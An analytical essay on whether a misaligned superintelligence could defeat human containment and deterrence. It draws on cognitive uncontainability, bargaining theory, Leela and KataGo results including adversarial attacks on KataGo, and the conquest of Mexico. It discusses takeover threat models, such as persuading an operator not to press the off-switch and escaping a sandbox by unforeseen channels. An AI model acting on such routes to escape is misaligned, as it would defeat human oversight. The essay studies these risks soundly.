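# Could a superintelligence strip humans of their bargaining power by means nobody foresaw?

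## The argument, and what human leverage consists of

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Nobody has built one, but philosophers, computer scientists and, more recently, scholars of international relations have asked what would happen if somebody did and the system's goals conflicted with those of the people around it. Humans would start with some bargaining power, because they could keep the system on a computer with few connections to the outside, threaten to switch it off, or offer it goods and services that it could not easily get without them.

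According to one argument, humans could not rely on any of this leverage, because a much more intelligent system could find strategies they cannot anticipate, such as a new technology or an unusually effective way of persuading people. A safeguard designed without knowledge of a strategy might not stop it. Sceptics answer that physics and the slowness of experiments limit what any mind can do, and that each further gain in intelligence helps less than the one before.

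People can easily confuse two conclusions in this dispute. The weak one is that humans cannot be confident of keeping their leverage over a superintelligence, and the strong one is that they would in fact lose it. A person can accept the weak conclusion and reject the strong one, and even good evidence for the weak conclusion may not support the strong one.

An AI system is misaligned when it has goals that conflict with those of the humans it affects. Such a system need not be malicious. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that a superintelligence with no hostile intentions could still harm people as a by-product, for instance by consuming resources they need. Whether a superintelligence would be misaligned is a large, separate dispute. The argument about leverage assumes misalignment, since nobody needs leverage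 over a system that already shares their goals.

Leverage is the loss one side can impose on the other, or the benefit it can withhold, if they reach no agreement. A union's leverage over an employer is mostly the work its members can withhold. Containment means limiting the channels through which an AI system can affect the world, for example by disconnecting it from the internet and letting only one person read its output on one screen. Deterrence means preventing an action by credibly threatening a response that would leave the actor worse off than if it had not acted.

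### Strategies that nobody can list

The central idea comes from *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when an observer cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind, and so cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the observer and on the domain, meaning a setting with its own options and rules. A powerful chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, who cannot imagine everything it might play. The same program is easy to contain in the room where the game takes place, because the novice knows it will not reach out and knock over the board.

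An agent is usually uncontainable because it is smarter than the observer, since anyone who could foresee its every move could play as well as it does. But Yudkowsky allows that a program less competent than a human overall may also surprise humans, by searching a part of the space of strategies that they handle badly. An uncontainable agent can therefore surprise its opponents and still lose to them, which matters when the argument moves from surprise to defeat.

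In *strong uncontainability*, the observer also lacks relevant facts. A LessWrong page on the idea defines a strongly uncontainable agent as one that can use strategies that work through causes the observer cannot yet model, so the observer would not expect them to succeed even after hearing exactly what they were. For example, someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house might think of running cool water from a nearby river over its surfaces. If shown a sketch of an air conditioner, without a demonstration or explanation, they would not recognise it as a solution. Thinking faster would not help much because, as the page explains, they do not know how pressure relates to temperature or how electricity can power a compressor's motor.

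A review committee would be worth having against an agent that is uncontainable only in the ordinary sense, because humans might recognize a dangerous plan when they read it, even if they had failed to think of it. If the agent were strongly uncontainable, the committee could read the whole plan and still pass it as harmless.

Neither form holds everywhere. A perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies, because humans can play that game perfectly too. *Advanced agent properties*, a page on Arbital, the online encyclopaedia that first carried Yudkowsky's entry, therefore overstates things slightly when it describes a superintelligence as strictly better than all humans on every cognitive problem. The argument needs only the claim that a superintelligence is better at nearly every kind of thinking, and nobody should claim more than that.

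### The premises and the weak conclusion

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Human safeguards block the options that humans can list.
2. A superintelligence searches a larger set of options, under rules that humans only partly know.
3. So the safeguards may miss the option that serves the superintelligence best.

The weak conclusion follows directly: if the safeguards may miss the best option, humans cannot be confident that their leverage would survive it.

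Arbital describes the problem behind the first premise: if people rule out particular strategies, a powerful planner will turn to the nearest one they haven't ruled out. For example, an AI system that is forbidden to disable its off-switch may persuade the operator not to press it.

An obvious objection to the premise is that a safeguard need not work from a list of plans. A locked door stops burglars whose schemes the householder never imagined, and containment is supposed to work the same way, by narrowing the AI's channels until it has few options of any kind. *Strong uncontainability* treats it as an open question whether restricting what goes into and out of a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) could keep the complexities of human psychology out of play and leave the AI only a small set of uninteresting options. It asks whether the highest reasonable confidence in such a sandbox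 is nearer 20% or 80%, and gives no answer.

Yudkowsky jokingly replies to the locked door that the tic-tac-toe player is containable only so long as it cannot make some transistors act as a radio, escape onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. His serious point is that whoever seals the channels also works from a list of what counts as a channel. The first premise therefore survives in a weaker form, because sealing the known channels blocks many unforeseen plans but not those that use a channel nobody thought of.

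The second premise depends on what Arbital calls the richness of a problem. On a rich problem, more computing power keeps yielding improvements, large or small, on the best solution so far. A problem can lack richness because people have already explored it completely, as with tic-tac-toe, or because it has one excellent solution and all the others are equally poor, so nothing guides the search. In the second case, a superintelligence may do no better than a human.

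Another page from the same body of writing, *real is rich*, asserts that almost all real-world problems are rich, or could be for all anyone knows, because real things are entangled with so many other real things. In a chess game played in an actual room, for example, besides moving the pieces, a player could annoy the opponent, bribe him with candy, drug him, switch pieces while he looks away, pay off the referees or sabotage the cameras so that he appears to have cheated. According to the page, people should assign a probability of at least one in three to the claim that every superintelligence is cognitively uncontainable if its options go beyond those of a machine that deals only with what follows from the axioms of set theory. That is a modest figure for so sweeping a thesis, and it covers only whether humans could foresee the options, not whether any of them would succeed.

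There is evidence on both sides about how many of the world's rules humans have yet to learn. *Strong uncontainability* argues from history that humans are missing some: the tenth century could not have contained the twentieth, even though the people of both were the same species, and it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know the true laws of the universe. Human psychology is also complicated, and past discoveries of ways to exploit it often came as surprises. But people know some domains very well. Chemists, for example, understand their rules precisely enough to say that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. The absence of visible alien civilisations (the Fermi paradox) is also weak evidence against surprises such as faster-than-light travel.

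Both sides have a point, because known rules exclude particular actions much more firmly than they exclude particular results. The chemistry rules out one way of getting gold, but an agent that wanted the gold in order to buy something could instead steal that thing or talk its owner into giving it away.

Because the third step contains the word "may", nobody has to describe a winning strategy to defend it. Critics find this suspicious. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, asked in a 2025 essay how anyone can "constructively define" something that people by hypothesis cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, and biological warfare has turned out to be a real risk. This reply works against anyone who sets the probability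 at zero, but it gives no reason to set it high, because many things that are hard to conceive of are also improbable.

### The premise that the strong conclusion needs

To get from doubt to defeat, the argument requires one more premise.

4. Among the options that the safeguards miss, at least one would in fact defeat human leverage, and the superintelligence could find it and carry it out with the time and means it had.

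The first three steps mostly concern the limits of human knowledge. The fourth is a claim about the world, so human ignorance cannot establish it. Arbital claims only that if people do not know all the rules of a domain, they may be unable to put a low upper bound on the AI's chance of success. That is a reason not to assume humans are safe, but it does not show that the AI will succeed.

Premise 4 can fail in several ways. Physics may permit no such option. If it does permit one, the option may be impossible to find without years of experiments, or it may require factories, materials or helpers that the system does not have. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, address these doubts in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the best-known recent statement of the strong conclusion. The online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, lists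 objections that the book's sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", answers: that even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics, that a decisive technological lead would take a long time to develop, and that an AI stuck inside a computer cannot threaten anyone.

They argue for premise 4 without relying on any particular plan of attack. Their best guess, quoted by Quirk in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, is that a superintelligence would attack with "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible". They concede that the exact angle of attack is "a hard call". Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that a hard call is a prediction about a path, which small variations in the world could change drastically, while an easy call is a prediction about an endpoint. For example, an ice cube in a cup of water will melt, though nobody can trace its molecules,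 and the chess program Stockfish will beat an ordinary player, though the player cannot foresee its moves. On this view, humanity's defeat is an easy call even though the path to it is unknown.

This is a legitimate form of inference, and people use it successfully about chess programs because everyone has seen them win many times. There is no such record for a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence, so the inference has to rely on a resemblance to cases that do have one. Rendall and colleagues use a different comparison when they suggest that human speculation about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. This assumes that the gap in ability would be as wide as the one between gorillas and humans, and would matter as much.

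Sceptics dispute the comparison with chess. Windows on Theory, a blog on theoretical computer science, argues that a battle between AIs and humans would be different because the humans could use all the tools available to them. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that in some domains, such as predicting what a human brain will do, performance has a limit that no amount of thinking can raise.

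### Who presses the argument and who resists it

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these concerns to a wide academic readership. Rendall and colleagues cite it for two of the claims that make the argument urgent: that the first actor to reach superintelligence might be able to take over the world, and that more power and resources would help an AI with almost any goal. Yudkowsky and Soares go furthest, writing in another part of their supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, that AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone than to keep people alive. They add that they did not mean their book's title to convey complete certainty.

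*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into camps, two of which take opposite sides on this question. Adherents of the extinction doctrine think humans could not regain control of a superintelligence once it pursued goals incompatible with human goals. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without bringing radically new capabilities, which in effect denies premise 4. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon (2025) doubts that even a superintelligence could easily overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces.

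In its review of the 2025 book, Lawfare, an American outlet on law and national security, listed whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity as one of three questions the book left open. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* criticized the book on other grounds but accepted that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone.

### A measure of leverage

Leverage comes in degrees, and "collapse" is too vague to test against a case. Fearon's work on war offers a way to put numbers on leverage. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he asked why states fight when a settlement beforehand would spare both sides the losses of war. Suppose two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 on average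 to each ($50 minus $20). Neither should accept less than that, and any split that gives each of them more than $30 leaves both better off than a fight.

The same reasoning applies to a misaligned superintelligence and humanity. Let everything in dispute be worth 1. Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning a conflict and *c* what the conflict costs it, in the same units. By fighting, the AI can expect *p* − *c*. Fearon's model stops there, but humans may also have something to offer, so let *g* be the extra value that only human cooperation creates. A deal then has 1 + *g* to divide. The AI will refuse any deal that gives it less than *p* − *c*, and the most that humans can keep is the remainder:

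(1 + *g*) − (*p* − *c*) = 1 − *p* + *c* + *g*

This is a ceiling on what humans could get, and an AI that negotiates well would try to leave them far less. The floor is what humans could expect from fighting, which is 1 − *p* minus their own costs. If *c* is larger than *p*, fighting would leave the AI worse off than getting nothing, so the ceiling is the whole 1 + *g*.

Fearon assumes that *p* has a true value, even if the sides disagree about it, that the stake is divisible, and that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. These assumptions are plausible for states, but the last is less safe for an AI, whose goals might favour long shots. Such a system would hold out for more than *p* − *c*, which would lower the human ceiling. Fearon also notes that *c* measures costs relative to what the winner stands to gain, so destroying an expensive data centre could be a large cost to a company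 but a tiny one to a system contending for control of the planet. Even when there is a deal that both sides prefer, they may fail to reach it or keep it, since either may hide its strength or break its promises.

Each part of the formula corresponds to a source of leverage. The term 1 − *p* comes from resisting, because humans can demand something if the AI might lose. Containment works mainly through this term, by making it harder for the AI to win. The term *c* comes from harming. Deterrence relies on it, and it counts even if the AI is sure to win. The term *g* comes from helping. Humans who run the power stations and chip factories that an AI needs can withhold their work, as long as the AI has no substitute for it.

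Suppose first that humans have no help to offer, so *g* = 0. If *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.2, the AI expects 0.4 from a fight, and humans can keep at most 0.6. They could hold out for more than half of what is at stake even though they would probably lose the conflict. The strong conclusion corresponds to a case like *p* = 0.99 and *c* = 0.01, where the AI expects 0.98 from a fight and humans can keep at most 0.02.

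Changing one number at a time shows how much premise 4 requires. If *p* stays at 0.99 but *c* rises to 0.5, as if the humans could wreck half the prize while losing, the ceiling returns to 0.51. If *c* goes back to 0.01 and human cooperation adds 0.5, the ceiling is 0.52. A winning strategy that nobody foresaw therefore strips humans of their bargaining power only if the AI loses little in winning and has little use for human help afterwards.

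The weak conclusion requires only that humans cannot tell which of these situations they are in. Someone who gave even odds to the two cases without human help would put the average ceiling at 0.31, which is right in neither. If she insisted on 0.6 and the second case were the real one, the AI would do better to fight.

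## Chess and Go: superhuman play under fixed rules

Board games are the one setting where people can measure superhuman strategy, because everyone knows the rules, every game has a result, and two players can meet as often as they like. In the formula for leverage, these games provide evidence only about *p*, the stronger side's chance of winning. The winner of a chess game loses nothing by playing and has no use for the loser's help afterwards, so *c* and *g* are both zero.

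### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

Yudkowsky points out that anyone who could foresee every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play chess at least as well as it did.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues by contradiction that no person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence. If a person could, she could make the same decisions herself, which would make her as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

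The proof rules out only precise and consistent prediction. Yampolskiy grants that forecasts can still be better than random, and some individual moves are easy to predict. If a grandmaster's king is in check and only one move is legal, even a beginner can predict that move.

The proof also doesn't account for the fact that a person can predict a player without matching its skill by running a copy of it. If a chess program always plays the same move in a given position, someone with a copy can write down its next move without understanding it. If we say that the person and the copy together are as smart as the program, then the proof applies only to people without such help, and developers who keep an AI system on their own computers have it.

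The result and the set of legal moves remain predictable. As Yampolskiy says, the developers of Deep Blue and of AlphaZero, a later program that taught itself chess and Go, could predict only that their programs would try to win, and the programs did win. A spectator who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move still knows that each of its bishops will stay on squares of one colour.

### Move 37

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, four games to one in Seoul. Lee recalled in *8 years later* that he had expected an easy victory.

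In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, told Google Arts & Culture that the move went against all conventional teaching and that no experienced human would have played it. He said AlphaGo had calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a player would choose it. A stone placed at random on one of the board's roughly 325 empty points would have landed there about thirty times as often. AlphaGo's figure measured how unusual the move was for a human, not how good it was.

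Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, writes that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Hassabis runs the company that built AlphaGo, and not everyone thought the move had settled the game. An Younggil, a professional who reviewed it, said the lead had changed hands several times before the endgame. Later computer analysis still supported the move. When KataGo, a newer and stronger program, analysed the position for AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), its top choice was one other exchange of moves followed by exactly the same move.

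Lee and the commentators knew all the rules of Go, whereas someone in the eleventh century would lack the facts needed to understand an air conditioner. Yet when experts saw the move, they thought it was bad. A panel of professionals told to block AlphaGo's most dangerous moves would probably have let this one through. Human reviewers can therefore read a dangerous plan and miss its point even when they know every rule it relies on, because they can't follow the consequences far enough.

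The weaker side can produce surprises too. In the fourth game, Lee was helped to victory by his move 78, which also had a one in ten thousand chance of being played, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*.

### How large a head start offsets superior skill

AlphaGo and Lee started on equal terms, but humans would start with an advantage over a new AI system because they would control the power stations, the armies and the off-switch. Chess players have long tested how much such a head start is worth by playing at "odds", where the stronger player removes one of their own pieces before the game.

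To compare results, chess players use Elo ratings. If player A is rated *d* points above player B, A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

At an event in Jerusalem in November 2025, the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero played 31 games without one of its rooks, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5. It scored 22 points, or 0.71 per game. The formula gives an expected score of 0.71 when *d* is about 155. Its opponents had an average rating of 2166, so Leela without a rook performed like a player rated 2321. FIDE master, the lowest of the three main international titles, requires a rating of 2300.

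Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes conditions that otherwise favoured the humans. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, and prize money for wins and draws. Leela played at blitz speed (a few minutes per game), with up to 12 games at once on a home computer. The chess site Lichess scores accuracy by how closely a player's moves match an engine's best. No human won a game with an accuracy below 97%, and some lost with 90 to 92%.

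A harder test followed in March 2026, when the grandmaster Larry Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela started without its queen, and the human started without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players. Kaufman then gave the humans more time because of that result, but only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, came out ahead. The table shows how Leela did against players of different levels in both events, and in earlier blitz games against leading grandmasters.

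| Opponents | Human's head start | Time for the human | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters in the world's top 50 (59 games) | Rook | Mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 75% |
| Masters and international masters (17 games) | Rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 68% |
| Untitled players (14 games) | Rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 75% |
| One international master and one player rated 2081 (2 games) | Knight | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 100% |
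| Felix Xie, international master (57 games) | Queen for a knight | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | 56% |
| Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster (34 games) | Queen for a knight | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | 41% |

Leela's advantage shrank when its human opponents had more time to think. Starting without a rook, it performed at a rating of 2909 in blitz but at 2321 when the humans had 90 minutes, a difference of nearly 600 points. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) values a rook at 4.6 points of material and each point at roughly 70 Elo, so a rook is worth about 320 Elo. On these rough figures, the extra thinking time helped the humans more than the extra rook did. Leela Chess Zero estimates that in long games, an international master rated about 2400 would break even with a rook's head start, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 would break even with a knight's.

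The humans who won tended to do so by simplifying the game. In Jerusalem, the winners simplified into endgames they could win. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post that collects the results of thousands of these games, had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games of chess. Leela started without its bishops and knights, and he beat it on about his tenth attempt by exchanging pieces until it had so few possible moves that he could check each one for danger. He contained Leela by limiting its options, and this worked because he knew that his list of its moves was complete.

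The online results may overstate Leela's strength, according to the post, because people who keep winning get bored and stop, and because Leela's quick replies tempt people to hurry. Leela's developers also trained it specifically for odds games, against a model of typical human play. Even so, the post recommends a few games against Leela to anyone who assumes that structural advantages usually beat intelligence.

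In Go, the best human needs less help. Lantz reports in *go lives* that Shin Jinseo, a Korean grandmaster, played three games against KataGo in 2026 with a two-stone handicap, roughly one extra move at the start. He lost the first and won the other two. Three games are weak evidence, but they suggest that a program can be far stronger than nearly everyone and still lose to a very good player who has a slight head start.

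So a head start does not guarantee a win, but it can be too large for any amount of skill to overcome. A player with only a king cannot give checkmate, so Premise 4, the claim that a winning option exists and the AI could carry it out, is false in that position however well the AI plays.

### The attacks on KataGo

All these results come from ordinary play, in which people try to win by playing well. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead searched for a weak spot in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own neural network to predict KataGo's replies. Yampolskiy's proof overlooks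 this kind of prediction by copying.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost all 1,000 games of a new test.

The researchers then repeated the search and found a more serious weakness. The second adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

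This adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, which already makes KataGo much stronger than any human. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions a move, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing that went into KataGo.

The adversary beats KataGo, but it is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. Those amateurs would lose to professionals, and professionals lose to KataGo. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they place every player on a single scale.

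Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the trick from the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have repeated the attack against KataGo and four other Go programs.

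KataGo's developers began to repair the weakness in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. This worked against the original adversary, but after further training the adversary won 47% of its games against the repaired program when the program searched 4,096 positions a move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of repair:

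- **More training on the known trick.** They attacked KataGo's May 2024 version, which had more than twice as much of this training as the version that had already failed. A new adversary won 56% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions a move.
- **An arms race.** They alternated nine rounds of attack and defence. The last attacker in the series won 42% of games at the same high setting. An attacker trained separately, with less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% at 512 positions a move but only 4% at 4,096.
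- **A different kind of neural network.** They built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a design that processes the board differently from KataGo's. An adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 positions a move.

The repairs made attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack is easy. But none of the three withstood a newly trained attacker, and no defence published since seems to have done so. In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one contributor had hoped that KataGo had only one or two bugs, but feared that it had so many errors that a new search would always find another. The 2024 results fit the second possibility better, although most of the new attacks were variants of the same ring trick.

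If KataGo stands for the superintelligence, the attacks are good news for humans, because they show that a system can be superhuman in normal play and still have a flaw that an ordinary expert can exploit. To find that flaw, however, the researchers needed a frozen copy of their opponent, a great deal of computing and the freedom to lose without consequences. A developer might well have all three with an AI it has contained, but nobody would have them against a system that was already acting in the world and changing its methods.

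KataGo can also represent the humans in this comparison. It played Go far better than its attacker, and its developers patched every weakness they learned of, but new searches kept finding ways to beat it. This supports the first premise of the argument about leverage, that safeguards block the options their designers can list, even in a game with complete rules and a weaker attacker.

### Does chess strength grow too slowly to matter?

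The Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten drew a sceptical lesson from chess on the blog of CITP, the university's technology policy centre. The ratings of the best chess programs rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while their computing power and the performance of their algorithms grew exponentially. Playing strength therefore grew roughly with the logarithm of these inputs.

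Felten argues that machines which design better machines would not inevitably set off an "intelligence explosion". If designing machines is like playing chess, each gain in a designer's intelligence produces a much smaller gain in its designs. In his model, intelligence grows with time *T* as *T* log *T*, barely faster than linear growth. Felten admits that nobody knows whether machine design is like chess, but he finds it very plausible.

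Slow gains in rating can still decide nearly every game, because the Elo scale is logarithmic. By the formula above, a lead of *d* points means the stronger player scores 10^(*d*/400) points for each point the weaker one scores. Suppose, for illustration, that every doubling of computing power adds 50 Elo points. Eight doublings then give a lead of 400 points and a score of ten to one, and sixteen give 800 points and a hundred to one. An early version of Leela already scored ten to one against a grandmaster. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* reports that Tang took 4 points out of 44 in a match without odds.

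Felten's straight line is therefore compatible with the lopsided scores, since it describes how fast a program improves rather than who wins once one side is ahead. If his argument is right, a superintelligence could take longer to arrive, but that gives people little reason to think they could beat it.

The argument has more force when the stronger side starts behind. On the same illustrative figures, making up for a missing rook, worth about 320 Elo points, would take between six and seven doublings of computing power, or nearly ninety times as much. But Leela's developers also trained networks specifically for odds games and changed how the program searches. An estimate based on computing power would have missed the gains from those changes, and the developers expect odds play to keep improving much faster than ordinary chess.

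### When the rules are only partly known

A player who starts a queen ahead of Leela can be sure that Leela will not invent a new piece. That certainty makes the head start valuable and is why exchanging pieces works. Outside board games, people know only some of the rules. An army or an off-switch gives its owners an advantage against actions they have foreseen, but a superintelligence might act in a way that makes that advantage useless. To that extent, board games make the human position look safer than it is.

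The comparison with chess and Go also makes the AI's position look easier than it is. According to Hassabis, AlphaZero learned chess within hours, starting from only the rules. Those rules are all a computer needs to simulate the game perfectly, so AlphaZero could practise as much as it needed to, and losing did no harm. No such simulator exists for a conflict with humanity. A superintelligence would have to work out the missing rules from the evidence it had, and if its first attempt failed, humans might switch it off before it could try again.

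## The Spanish conquest of Mexico as a precedent

Real conflicts have no complete rulebook, so people turn to history for evidence about them. Writers on AI most often choose the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Between 1519 and 1521, Hernán Cortés and a few hundred Spaniards, with a great many local allies, overthrew the Aztec empire of several million people. The Mexica, who ruled the empire from the island city of Tenochtitlan, had never fought an enemy with guns, horses or steel.

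In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the conquest as an example of surprise, since people who knew only bows, clubs and spears had no reason to expect a gun. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use it as an example of power. They say a country that alone possessed superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. The conqueror in their comparison is a government that commands an AI, rather than an AI acting for itself.

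The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) makes the fullest argument in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. He is answering people who think an AI starting out in a laboratory, with little money and no army, would need godlike powers to defeat the rest of the world combined. Besides Cortés, he cites Francisco Pizarro, who entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who by 1513 had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with only somewhat better technology and cunning than its enemies can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, even if it has a tiny share of the world's resources, knows little about those enemies at first and is quarrelling internally. He warns that he is not a historian and that a few case studies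 prove nothing about AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on the Mexica having lost to something they could not have expected. Kokotajlo's argument depends on the Spaniards having had only modest advantages, and it is much weaker if those advantages were enormous.

### From the landing to the siege

Kokotajlo puts the force that landed in 1519 at about 500 men and 13 horses, while Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, part of a university textbook, gives 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon.

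Much of the familiar story comes from Cortés, who had reasons to slant it. In *Burying the White Gods*, the historian Camilla Townsend (2003) explains that he had sailed from Cuba without the governor's permission and needed to justify himself to the king. The king could annex only territories that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war, so it helped Cortés to say that the Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, had submitted before his people rebelled.

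In July 1519 Cortés sent one ship to Spain with news, scuttled the others so his men could not turn back, and marched inland. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Mexica, fought him briefly. After he had burned more than ten villages, they became his most important allies. By November he was in Tenochtitlan, a city of about a quarter of a million people.

Cortés wrote that he arrested Moctezuma a week later and ruled the empire through him for over five months. Kokotajlo's account also has the Spaniards ruling through a captive emperor, but Townsend finds the early arrest hard to believe. The Spaniards numbered about 500, had a single translator, and depended on their hosts for every meal. Cortés had men who could build ships, yet he sent nobody word of his triumph. His letters also alternate between describing Moctezuma as a prisoner and as in control. Townsend thinks the Spaniards probably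 put Moctezuma in irons in April 1520, when a larger Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez landed to arrest Cortés.

The date of Moctezuma's capture matters to the analogy. If Cortés took over an empire within a week by kidnapping its ruler, that would be a striking example of a small force winning with one unexpected move. On Townsend's account, Cortés was a guest for five months and then took Moctezuma hostage because he was in trouble.

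Cortés marched to the coast and won over Narváez's soldiers. Meanwhile, the men he had left in the capital attacked warriors who were dancing at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. At the end of June 1520 the Spaniards fled by night along the causeways. According to Townsend, between 400 and 600 of them died, along with at least a thousand Tlaxcalans. Cortés lost roughly as many Spaniards in the retreat as he had originally brought to Mexico.

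Cortés recovered in Tlaxcala while smallpox spread through the region. Seven ships arrived with men and supplies in mid-1520, and three more early the next year. On 28 April 1521 he counted about 900 Spaniards, 86 of them on horseback, and 18 guns. Kokotajlo estimates that between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors fought beside them. The final siege of Tenochtitlan lasted three months, according to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*, and the city fell in August 1521, more than two years after the landing.

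### What the Mexica could have foreseen

Nobody in Mexico could have foreseen the smallpox epidemic, because the disease was new there and no European or Mexican of the time knew what caused it. Like an eleventh-century person shown a sketch of an air conditioner, the Mexica lacked the knowledge to predict the effect. But the Spaniards neither understood the epidemic nor planned it. The epidemic is therefore good evidence that people can lose a war through causes they know nothing about, but much weaker evidence that a clever opponent can discover such causes and use them on purpose.

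The weapons were a surprise at first, but the Mexica learned about them quickly. Moctezuma had watched the coast since the first sighting of a Spanish ship in 1517, and he sent court painters to record the numbers of men, horses and boats when Cortés landed. Townsend describes Mexica warriors using captured lances, making extra-long spears to bring down riders, and steering their canoes in zigzags so that gunners could not aim at them. They once lured two Spanish boats into shallow water and captured them. They sank a captured cannon in the lake because they had neither the ammunition nor the skill to fire it and did not want the Spaniards to recover it.

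By the time of the siege of Tenochtitlan, the Aztecs knew what Spanish weapons did, but they still could not make gunpowder. Foreseeing these weapons would have helped them only if they had done so early enough to build an industry that could produce them.

The popular story that the Mexica took Cortés for the god Quetzalcoatl, returning from the east as a prophecy had foretold, is probably a legend. Townsend finds little evidence that they ever seriously believed the Spaniards were gods, and no meaningful evidence that the prophecy existed before the conquest. Cortés never claimed in his letters that anyone took him for a god. The full story appeared only decades later, in texts that Spanish priests and their students compiled. It probably exaggerates how bewildered the Mexica were, which makes it a poor precedent for an AI that defeats people by exploiting their beliefs.

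The Mexica found the invaders' aims harder to understand than their guns. According to a later chronicle, Moctezuma asked priests and sages to search their libraries for any record of the strangers. Only one man could tell him anything useful. He said the first explorers were scouting a route and others would follow. The Spaniards knew there was a great king and came looking for him, whereas the Mexica could not have imagined an expedition to the Spanish court. In July 1520 the painter Albrecht Dürer was already admiring Aztec treasures at an exhibition in Brussels.

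It is less clear whether the Incas could have imagined the kidnapping of their ruler. In a comment on Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the transcript of a talk, one reader suggested that Pizarro was cognitively uncontainable in a weak sense, because inviting the Inca emperor to a meeting and seizing him fell outside the Incas' frame of reference. Another replied that the Incas understood deception well and that writing and books had not made European kings immune to ambush. The second commenter seems right that the Incas could have conceived of such a plan, but they had no reason to expect it from these particular visitors.

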